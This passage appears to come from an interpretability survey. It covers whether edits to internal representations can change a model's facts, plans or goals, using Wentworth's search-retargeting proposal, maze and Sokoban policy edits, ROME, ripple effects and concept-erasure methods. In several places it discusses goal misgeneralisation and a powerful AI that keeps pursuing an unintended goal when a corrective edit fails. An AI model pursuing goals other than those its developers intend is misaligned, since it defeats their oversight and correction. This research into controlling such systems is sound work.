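A model that accepts images could use one representation for both a photograph of a spider and the word "spider", or it could represent them separately and connect them only when it answers. There is some evidence of sharing. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to pictures. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that used the weights that score words to decode image patches inside vision-language models, so at least some visual information must be in a format those weights can decode.

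Separate models can organise their concepts in similar ways without sharing a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares lens vectors in language models and vision models, and finds that they agree approximately up to a rotation. The same applies to video models. In other words, the angles between concepts are similar, but the directions themselves are not. For example:

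| Concept | Language model | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

In both models, the angle between "cat" and "dog" is about 37 degrees. But the language model's cat vector, (1, 0), is perpendicular to the vision model's cat vector, so an experimenter would have to rotate it by 90 degrees before copying it into the vision model. A model that processes both images and text might learn this rotation, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" produce the same vector. Or it might keep the two vectors apart, as models that match images with captions do.

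Researchers can test whether a vision-language model uses the same representation for words and pictures by patching, which means replacing a representation from one with a representation from the other. They could show the model a photograph of an ant, ask how many legs the animal has, and replace the ant's representation with one recorded while the model read the word "spider". If the answer changed from "6" to "8", the model's answer to that question would depend on a representation that the word and the picture share. Researchers should also try the same patch when asking the model to describe the animal's colour or point to its position in the photograph, because the model could answer "8" and still describe and point to an ant. Similarly, a patch could make a model name French as the language of a Spanish passage but continue writing in Spanish.

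## Can an AI's goal be changed by redirecting one internal representation?

The swaps in language models changed one answer at a time. A more ambitious idea is to change a whole system's goal. Developers often train goal-directed behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes and adjusts the system's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more common. But several different goals can earn the same reward during training, so the developers can't be sure which one the system has learned. If the system already has a concept of what they want, they could try to connect its behaviour to that concept directly.

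### Pointing a search at a concept

John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of whatever it should aim at, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Set the target of that process to the concept.

The plan assumes that the AI has learned concepts close to human ones, and that it contains a general search process that can be given new targets. If both are true, the edit removes the inner alignment problem, where a system trained for one goal ends up pursuing another, but someone still has to choose a good target. Wentworth expects that researchers would have to combine several of the AI's concepts to form the target. He also expects them to repeat the edit during training to keep a partly trained system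 from acting on the wrong goal.

A comment under the post describes a similar plan for systems that learn a model of the world and, separately, a value for the things in it. Researchers would find a concept in the world model and set its value by hand. Suppose that a plan's score is the sum of the values of its concepts, each multiplied by how strongly the plan activates it, and that "money" has a value of 2:

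| Plan | Activation of "money" | Activation of "human flourishing" | Score if flourishing has value 0 | Score if flourishing has value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the value of "human flourishing" from 0 to 10 makes the system choose plan B over plan A without changing its representation of either concept. This is a readout change, much like the one in mice whose memory of a place came to attract them instead of frightening them.

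A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and developers can state its goal in words. This requires no access to the activations, but it relies on the model understanding the words as the developers do. In each version, the developers choose a goal from the concepts the system has already learned instead of trying to create one through rewards.

Finding the right concept may be difficult. Researchers could record which activations respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but those activations might represent a person saying the words rather than flourishing itself. A network can closely link a thing with its written symbol, as in CLIP's finance neuron. Concepts about the AI's own intentions, such as sincerely trying to help, are even harder to find because researchers can't evoke them just by showing the AI an image. The comment calls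 this the first-person problem.

### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to redirect a much simpler system, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network takes an image of the whole maze, passes it through 15 convolutional layers and outputs a probability for moving in each of the four directions and for staying still. It has no memory of earlier moves.

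During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so heading for that corner usually brought the mouse close to the cheese. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the system still navigates competently but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

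Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last is surprising because the mouse can't walk through walls, so a planner that only minimised the number of steps would need only the walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues.

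### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 map of the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in total. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive activations in 11 of the channels moved with it.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the activations of all 11 with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the action changed in 40% of cases. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly through the location of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

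A second measurement gave weaker support. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the first group of channels, as expected. But replacing those channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence the mouse in general. They also note that many small changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares.

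The researchers then edited the channels by hand. In channel 55, they set one of the network's 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had chosen by trial and error on a single maze. The mouse often, but not always, ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. In a comment under the team's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right.

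For a more careful measurement, the team removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to take the shortest path to each square after an edit targeting that square:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the correct first move, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on for *n* moves. For three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, about 0.71. Taking the root makes the scores of short and long paths comparable.

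In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1. The score measures how likely the mouse is to make the correct move at each step, not how often it reaches the target. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2, and an unedited mouse already tends to go to some squares. On a path of ten moves, a score of 0.647 corresponds to a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly, and 0.695 to a 2.6% chance, though a mouse that pauses or takes a wrong turn can still arrive later.

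### Why moving the real cheese works better

Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network probably has mechanisms for seeking cheese beyond the 11 channels they found.

The reasoning is the same as for the driving network with two copies of "red". Real cheese changes the image, so it changes every activation that depends on the cheese, while an edit changes only the activations the researchers know about. Suppose the mouse is attracted to a location by

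attraction = 1 × (found channels) + 0.5 × (other channels)

and that the top-right corner attracts it with a strength of 1.2. Real cheese activates both groups of channels, so its attraction is 1.5 and the mouse goes to it. An edit to the found channels produces an attraction of only 1, and the mouse goes to the corner.

However, the edits imitated cheese only crudely. They set one point in each map to a fixed value, whereas real cheese produces a pattern that differs between channels. This difference, rather than missing channels, may explain some of the gap. A better comparison would copy the 11 complete maps from a run with the cheese at the target. If real cheese still worked better, the missing information would have to be in the layer's other 117 channels, because later layers receive information only through this layer.

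### Does the edit change a belief or a goal?

The edits may change the network's representation of where the cheese is without changing the mouse's goal. A commenter on the team's blog post raised this objection, asking why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than a belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, when an experimenter replaces red with green in the driving network, the car drives on, but its rule is still to go on green.

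Another of the team's experiments supports the objection. The researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze while the mouse was at its starting square, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations at every step in 100 mazes greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead, so the size of the change can't explain the effect.

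Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. This suggests that the vector did not represent a general desire for cheese, which should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, which makes sense if the network had already detected the cheese.

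One of the researchers replied that a motivation has to consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place, which is normally wherever the cheese is. Edits to channels 55 and 88 have similar effects, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel seems to encourage the mouse to seek the cheese under slightly different conditions, which a simple record of the cheese's location would not do.

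Testing an agent that sometimes has to approach the cheese and sometimes avoid it could help show whether the channels record where the cheese is or produce the attraction itself. If they record the location, an edit should attract the agent when it has to approach the cheese and drive it away when it has to avoid the cheese. If they produce the attraction, the edit should attract the agent in both cases.

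The disagreement matters because giving a capable system a false belief is an unreliable way to control it. The commenter argued that nobody can predict which false belief would make an agent that makes complicated plans put, say, the red balls in the blue basket. The researcher agreed and doubted that retargeting would be practical for an AI with human-level general abilities. The team was more interested in how training produces motivations.

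Mini and colleagues came closer to changing a goal with a second vector. They altered a maze so that its top-right corner was higher up, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from its activations for the altered one. Adding the difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the network tracks a priority for going there and that the vector raises this priority. But subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. The vector may also contain information about the route, since it comes from a change to the map. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

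### Signals for "up" and the order of the keys

Later work on the same network found channels in its last convolutional layer that correspond to directions of movement. When one of them, channel 121, was highly active, the mouse usually went up. This was almost always the right way to the cheese when the cheese was in its training position, but when it was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of these cases, which usually led it to the corner instead of the cheese.

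Setting this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The mouse rarely needs to go up in those mazes, so removing the signal does little harm. The same edit would work poorly in mazes where the cheese is above the mouse. The experiment shows that part of the mouse's tendency to head for the old corner comes from an identifiable channel, but the edit doesn't replace one goal with another.

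The arrangement was different in a network trained to pursue several things. In the game Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. Researchers placed each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent walked towards it. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. Position along a shared direction therefore seemed to indicate which object was the target, whereas under the simplest linear representation hypothesis it would indicate the strength of one concept.

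The researchers then used a maze without locks, where the agent could reach any object first, and added one number to every activation in a layer:

| Number added | Object the agent usually collected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

The right number to add was hard to predict. In an earlier layer, for example, adding just 0.3 made the agent collect the red key in 75% of runs.

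The switch to green has a partial explanation. Negative activations mark the areas the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects. In one run, a channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number therefore makes the start of the game look like a later stage, when the agent already has the blue key and the green one is next. If this is right, the edit changes the network's record of its progress but not the learned order of the keys, so the question of whether an edit changes a belief or a goal arises here too. It is less clear why adding negative numbers leads the agent to the red key.

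Setting the activations for part of the maze to zero made the agent avoid that part in every test, although nothing blocked the path. An experimenter could therefore choose the agent's destination by zeroing all the other areas. The same 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of an area, whichever object was there. Both the original channels and the entries of sparse autoencoders responded to several objects at different levels, so there was no separate "green key" channel to activate.

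### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The mouse network may not search at all, so it can't be used to test the second step of Wentworth's proposal. Networks that play Sokoban are more relevant. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that solves levels with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. Nobody programmed the agent to plan or gave it a model of the game. It has three layers that each keep a memory between moves and update it three times per move.

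Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each classifier read only a layer's 32 activations for that square. These classifiers did far better than ones that read the board itself, so the network had computed much of the answer. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

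To check whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the classifier's weights for "never" to the activations at the squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads into it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

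| Edited layer | Agent's own route: trained weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Box's route: trained weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The classifier's weights worked well here as a vector for inserting the concept, although such weights can be the wrong choice for this. Random weights of a similar size also succeeded surprisingly often, possibly because almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the agent avoid it. Their success rate varied widely from one set to another, and the trained weights did much better on average, particularly in the third layer.

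These edits change the agent's plan but not its goal, since it still pushes every box onto a target. They show that the network stores a plan that other parts of it follow, and that an edit in one place can change behaviour many moves later.

It is less certain whether the network builds the plan by searching. Bush and colleagues found that it extends several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, the plan improved over the 15 extra updates. They think this strongly resembles a search from both ends. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports that the plan drives the agent's moves and improves with more computation, but leaves open whether the network searches or just refines its plan using rules of thumb. *Path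 Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how one such network represents and builds its plan, including the convolutional weights involved, and reports that the results hold for four other independently trained networks.

If the network does extend plans backward from the targets, an experimenter could try to change its goal by editing its representation of the board so that an ordinary square is marked as a target, then seeing whether the agent pushes a box there. But this would give the agent another false belief about the board. Making it pursue a different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from the walls, might require changing the weights that extend the plan.

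### Is there a search to retarget?

Many comments on Wentworth's proposal concern whether a trained AI would contain a search process separable from its goal. One critic considers the idea that it would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence. Trying out plans also takes a lot of computation, so training may favour shortcuts. If a system generates ten good plans and chooses the best, most of its skill lies in generating the plans, and changing how it chooses would achieve little.

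The critics' main example is A*, a standard search method. It repeatedly continues from the position with the lowest sum of steps already taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose a maze forks after one step. The left branch is 9 squares from the cheese and 3 from the exit, and the right branch is 2 squares from the cheese and 8 from the exit. An engineer changes the target from the cheese to the exit. If the program calculates its estimates from the current target, they become 3 and 8, and it tries the left branch first. If it uses estimates it learned for the cheese, they remain 9 and 2, so it starts down the right branch and searches unnecessary squares before it finds the exit, if it finds the exit in time.

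A reply in the same discussion points out that a general method can produce the estimates. In a maze, for example, the program can estimate the distance to any target by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. Such shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the goal, so they would still work if the target changed.

Another critic replies with the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with specialised knowledge of what wins games. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its estimates of who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Defenders answer that they are more concerned with AI that can handle many new tasks than with such specialised programs, and that this kind of AI must already be able to apply its abilities to new goals. The critic accepts that such a system could pursue the new goal but expects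 it to do so less well, and to lose out to unedited systems.

People can plan a party, find housing for 13 people or ship books abroad, so they must have some search process that accepts new targets. But something also decides which target to pursue next, and if an edit doesn't change that part, its effect might last only until the next decision. The answer proposed in the discussion is to retarget only the outermost search and let it set smaller goals as before. To do that, researchers would have to identify which search process directs the others.

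### Concepts that change after the edit

Even a successful edit may not last if the AI keeps learning. Suppose a red light produces (1, 0) in the driving network and a green light produces (0, 1), and an engineer connects a motivation signal to the first number, which represents "red". After more training, red produces (0.6, 0.8) and green produces (0.8, −0.6). The rest of the network has adapted, but the motivation signal still depends only on the first number, so it is now stronger for green (0.8) than for red (0.6).

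The concept can also become unclear. "Human flourishing" is a loose collection of associations, and an AI that considers radically new technologies may meet cases where those associations conflict, such as a future in which people have replaced their bodies with machines. The person who edited the concept has no control over how the AI would decide whether such a future counts. Wentworth lists changes in an AI's concepts among the ways a target could fail. He guesses that concepts such as "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". A simpler target would also be easier for researchers to recognise inside the network.

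Timing is also a difficulty, because the AI has to learn the concept before anyone can connect a motivation to it, and until then it is pursuing something else. The comment that proposes setting values by hand suggests keeping the AI in a restricted environment during this period.

### Working with imperfect tools

Some critics object that retargeting needs almost complete knowledge of the network, while other safety methods can use partial knowledge. For example, two AIs could debate in front of a human judge, and one could point out that the other's activations show it considering a dangerous substance. That might help even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

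The maze results suggest that understanding part of how a network represents its goal gives only partial control over its behavior. By editing 11 channels, the researchers could often move the mouse, but when an edit failed, the network's original tendencies determined where it went. This is harmless in a maze, but a powerful AI with the same kind of failure would still pursue its old goal in situations the developers might not have tested. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for an AI far more intelligent than people, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He argues that if the plan's assumptions fail, many other safety plans will fail too, and that a system without a general search process might not be very dangerous.

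One commenter suggests using the tools only to read a system's target. If the target was wrong, developers could restart training with different settings and check again before releasing the system. This avoids editing the network, but it still requires the system to have a target that researchers can read. In the maze network, that would mean predicting whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner, and predictions based on the three distances were correct in only 82.4% of mazes.

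## Does knowing where a concept is stored tell you where to edit it?

Researchers who edit a network usually look first for the direction, channels or layer that carries a concept, then make their change there, assuming it is the best place for it. The most direct tests of that assumption use facts in language models, because a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower is easy to change and check.

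### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the place where a model recalls a fact, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the fact there. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. For the Eiffel Tower, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its activations. The model answers "Paris".
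2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activations at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of MLP layers brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that later attention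 layers copy the result to the position where the model predicts the answer.

ROME edits one of those MLP layers. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it first runs the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the activations inside the layer to get a key. It then searches for a layer output that makes the model answer "Rome" while leaving its continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" almost unchanged. Finally, it makes a rank-one change to the weights so that the key produces this new output, using the formula that Bau and colleagues developed for image generators.

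The edit also changes the model's responses to other prompts about the tower. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show an edited model that directs a traveller from Berlin to Rome to see the tower and suggests nearby places in Rome. They also used thousands of false facts to compare ROME with fine-tuning. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, where it was correct.

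| Method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had pointed. When the researchers edited late attention layers instead, the model gave the new fact when prompted with the original wording but not with other wordings. These results looked like good evidence that tracing finds the right place to edit.

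### 652 facts in GPT-J

But those results are averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, it should also predict which layer is best for editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers.

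As in other patching experiments, the tracing effect was the fraction of the lost probability recovered by restoring the activations. Edit success was the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in edit success they could explain:

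| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once you know which layer was edited, knowing the tracing result adds almost nothing to your ability to predict whether the edit succeeds. Tracing placed many facts, including some at layers 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Edits at layer 6 still had an average success score of 99%.

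The high scores also weaken the test. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's lower score, and there was little variation elsewhere for tracing to predict. However, tracing did no better at predicting whether an edit would carry over to other wordings or leave similar subjects unchanged. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

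Tracing was also of little use for the other kinds of edit that Hase and colleagues tried: erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer even when the subject was noisy, a task that closely matches the tracing procedure. Across ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. Its clearest contribution, about 3%, came from fine-tuning on the noisy subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

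### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. Suppose three layers affect the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". Layer 4 recognises the tower and adds 1 to the lead. Layer 10 adds three times the lead it receives, for any landmark. Layer 15 adds nothing. The lead is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the noisy one, and an editor wants to change the 4 to −4.

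| Layer | Contribution in the clean run | Lead after restoring only this layer's output in the noisy run | Contribution needed for a lead of −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Editing layer 4, 10 or 15 can make the model place the tower in Rome, although tracing shows no effect at layer 15. Tracing shows a large effect at layer 10 because information about Paris passes through it, but the weights that connect the tower to Paris are in layer 4. Restoring activations shows where they carry information, which may not be where the weights store it.

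Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit to one layer can override information accumulated across five or ten others, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, citing evidence that exchanging layers makes little difference. Hase and colleagues cite other evidence that arbitrary exchanges greatly damage a model, which makes it surprising that so many layers would work. The two findings may be compatible, since the project page describes the one Meng and colleagues cite as a test of swapping adjacent layers.

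On this account, tracing identifies which activations carry the information that leads to "Paris", while editing shows which weights can be changed to produce "Rome". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers found where a fact was stored, unless they also show that the same edit fails elsewhere. Many studies have used edits to confirm a location without testing the same edit in other places.

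Tracing still helped researchers decide which part of the computation to study. It pointed them to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But choosing a layer doesn't require a new trace for every fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ways of editing moral judgements in language models, skipped tracing and applied ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit.

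### Facts that should change too

If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. They built a test from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. For each edit, they asked about related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked on the original fact, and only questions about facts the model had known before the edit.

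One example edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The table shows average accuracy for GPT-2 XL after three kinds of edit. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. MEND uses a second network to make a training update more local.

| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who are the new sibling's siblings? | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
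| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| The edited fact, reached indirectly | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The last row may be the most worrying. ROME scored near-perfectly at inserting a fact, but the model lost most of the other facts tested about the same person. The edits still carried over to other names for the subject, such as Prince's full name, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

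Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model knows more related facts about popular subjects, so more of them have to change. It may also have learned some of those facts separately. For example, if the model associates the tower directly with France, changing the tower's city leaves that association in place. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

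Telling the model the new fact worked better than editing its weights. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question. With LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on logical consequences for popular subjects was 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. The model can evidently draw many of these conclusions when the fact is in its input, so the edit is responsible for much of the failure. But the much larger GPT-3 reached only 31.0% on the same kind of question with the prompt, partly because it often declined to answer, so the edit isn't responsible for all of the failure.

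In a sample of 200 cases where a ROME edit to LLaMA failed to spread, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%. It avoided answering in 45%, with replies such as "unknown", and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the other 34.5%.

Researchers disagree about which consequences are hardest to get right after an edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) says logical consequences are, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says questions that combine two facts are. On GPT-2 XL, the answer seems to depend on the editing method, since ROME does worst on logical consequences and MEND does worst on questions that combine two facts. *RIPPLECOT* also reports that accuracy generally falls as questions require more intermediate steps.

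ROME also fails in a more predictable way when a prompt reverses the fact. After ROME edits the fact "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model can still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle". The edit changes the layer's response to a key made from the words "Space Needle", and that key doesn't occur when the model reads only "Seattle". Meng and colleagues report that changing the fact in both directions requires two edits.

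### When a second edit undoes the first

The rank-one formula limits the disturbance to other keys but can't remove it, so the side effects of successive edits can add up. Suppose that a layer produces one number, where 1 means "Rome" and −1 means "Paris", and that its two weights are initially 0. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the edit changes the weights along the key itself:

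| | Weights | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| After setting the Eiffel Tower to "Rome" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After then setting the Louvre to "Paris" | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |

The Louvre edit almost erases the earlier one. ROME reduces such conflicts by using statistics on which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, but it calculates those statistics once and doesn't update them with the facts it has edited. Solving for both facts together would avoid the conflict here, because the weights (1, −2) give exactly 1 for the tower and −1 for the Louvre. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on one fact at a time, and Cohen and colleagues also studied single edits, so the scores above don't include damage that builds up over successive edits.

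### Erasing a concept and its traces

Concept erasure is more ambitious than changing one fact, because it aims to remove everything a model knows about a topic while preserving the rest. A model that can't answer questions about Harry Potter may still contain information that makes the topic easy to relearn.

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) looked for this information in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Most erasure methods change only MLP layers. They broke the embeddings down into directions that each belong to a small group of tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". They selected the directions that were much stronger in topic-specific words than in ordinary text, checked them with a language model, and subtracted them from those words' embeddings.

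They tested this step, called EMBER, on 18 topics, with and without existing methods. RMU trains a model to turn its activations for a topic into random vectors, and CRISP trains it to suppress the topic's sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers then trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the topic and tested it again. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%:

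| Method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| MLP edits by factorisation, and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

Before erasure, the model scored 84.4%. RMU seemed to have removed the topics completely with or without EMBER, and the difference appeared only after relearning. A second copy of the information in the embeddings would produce this result. Another possible explanation is that changing the embedding of a word such as "Hogwarts" makes any text about Harry Potter harder to learn from, even if the embedding had stored little of the topic.

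EMBER also reduced accuracy more than cruder changes to the same embeddings. Accuracy fell to 45.8% with EMBER alone, compared with 69.6% when each embedding was replaced with the average of the whole vocabulary and 76.9% when noise of the same basic size was added. Because all three methods edited the same words, the comparison shows that the direction of the change matters, but it doesn't test whether those words were the right ones to edit.

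EMBER left other meanings of a word largely intact. A Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry after EMBER erased Harry Potter from it. The edits did more damage to words closely tied to the erased topic. After EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The edits also applied only to English words, so the same knowledge might remain accessible in another language.

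Keeping edited activations close to natural ones, as the erasure method of Avitan and colleagues does, may limit such damage. Their method compares each activation only with unedited ones, so earlier steps can't distort its estimate of what is natural. In their experiments, edits constrained this way gave a better trade-off between removing a concept and preserving others than comparable edits that could move activations in any direction.

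Their measure of success is whether a newly trained classifier can still detect the concept. This tests removal more strictly than asking the model a few questions, but it doesn't show whether the model still uses what the classifier finds.

### Choosing components with a direction

Newer methods use a direction to decide which parts of a model to change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start with a steering vector, the difference between average activations for outputs with and without some property, such as truthfulness. Ordinary steering adds this vector to the activations while the model runs. *Steer2Edit* instead gives each attention head and each MLP neuron a score, *g*, for how closely its average output matches the vector. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The strength of the edit is

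strength = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many components receive one. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a head with a score of 0.5 gets an edit of strength 1, one with −0.35 gets −0.5, and one with 0.1 gets none. Each edit is a rank-one change that strengthens or weakens what the component already writes along the vector. Its effect also depends on the input, because it is largest where the component's own contribution is large.

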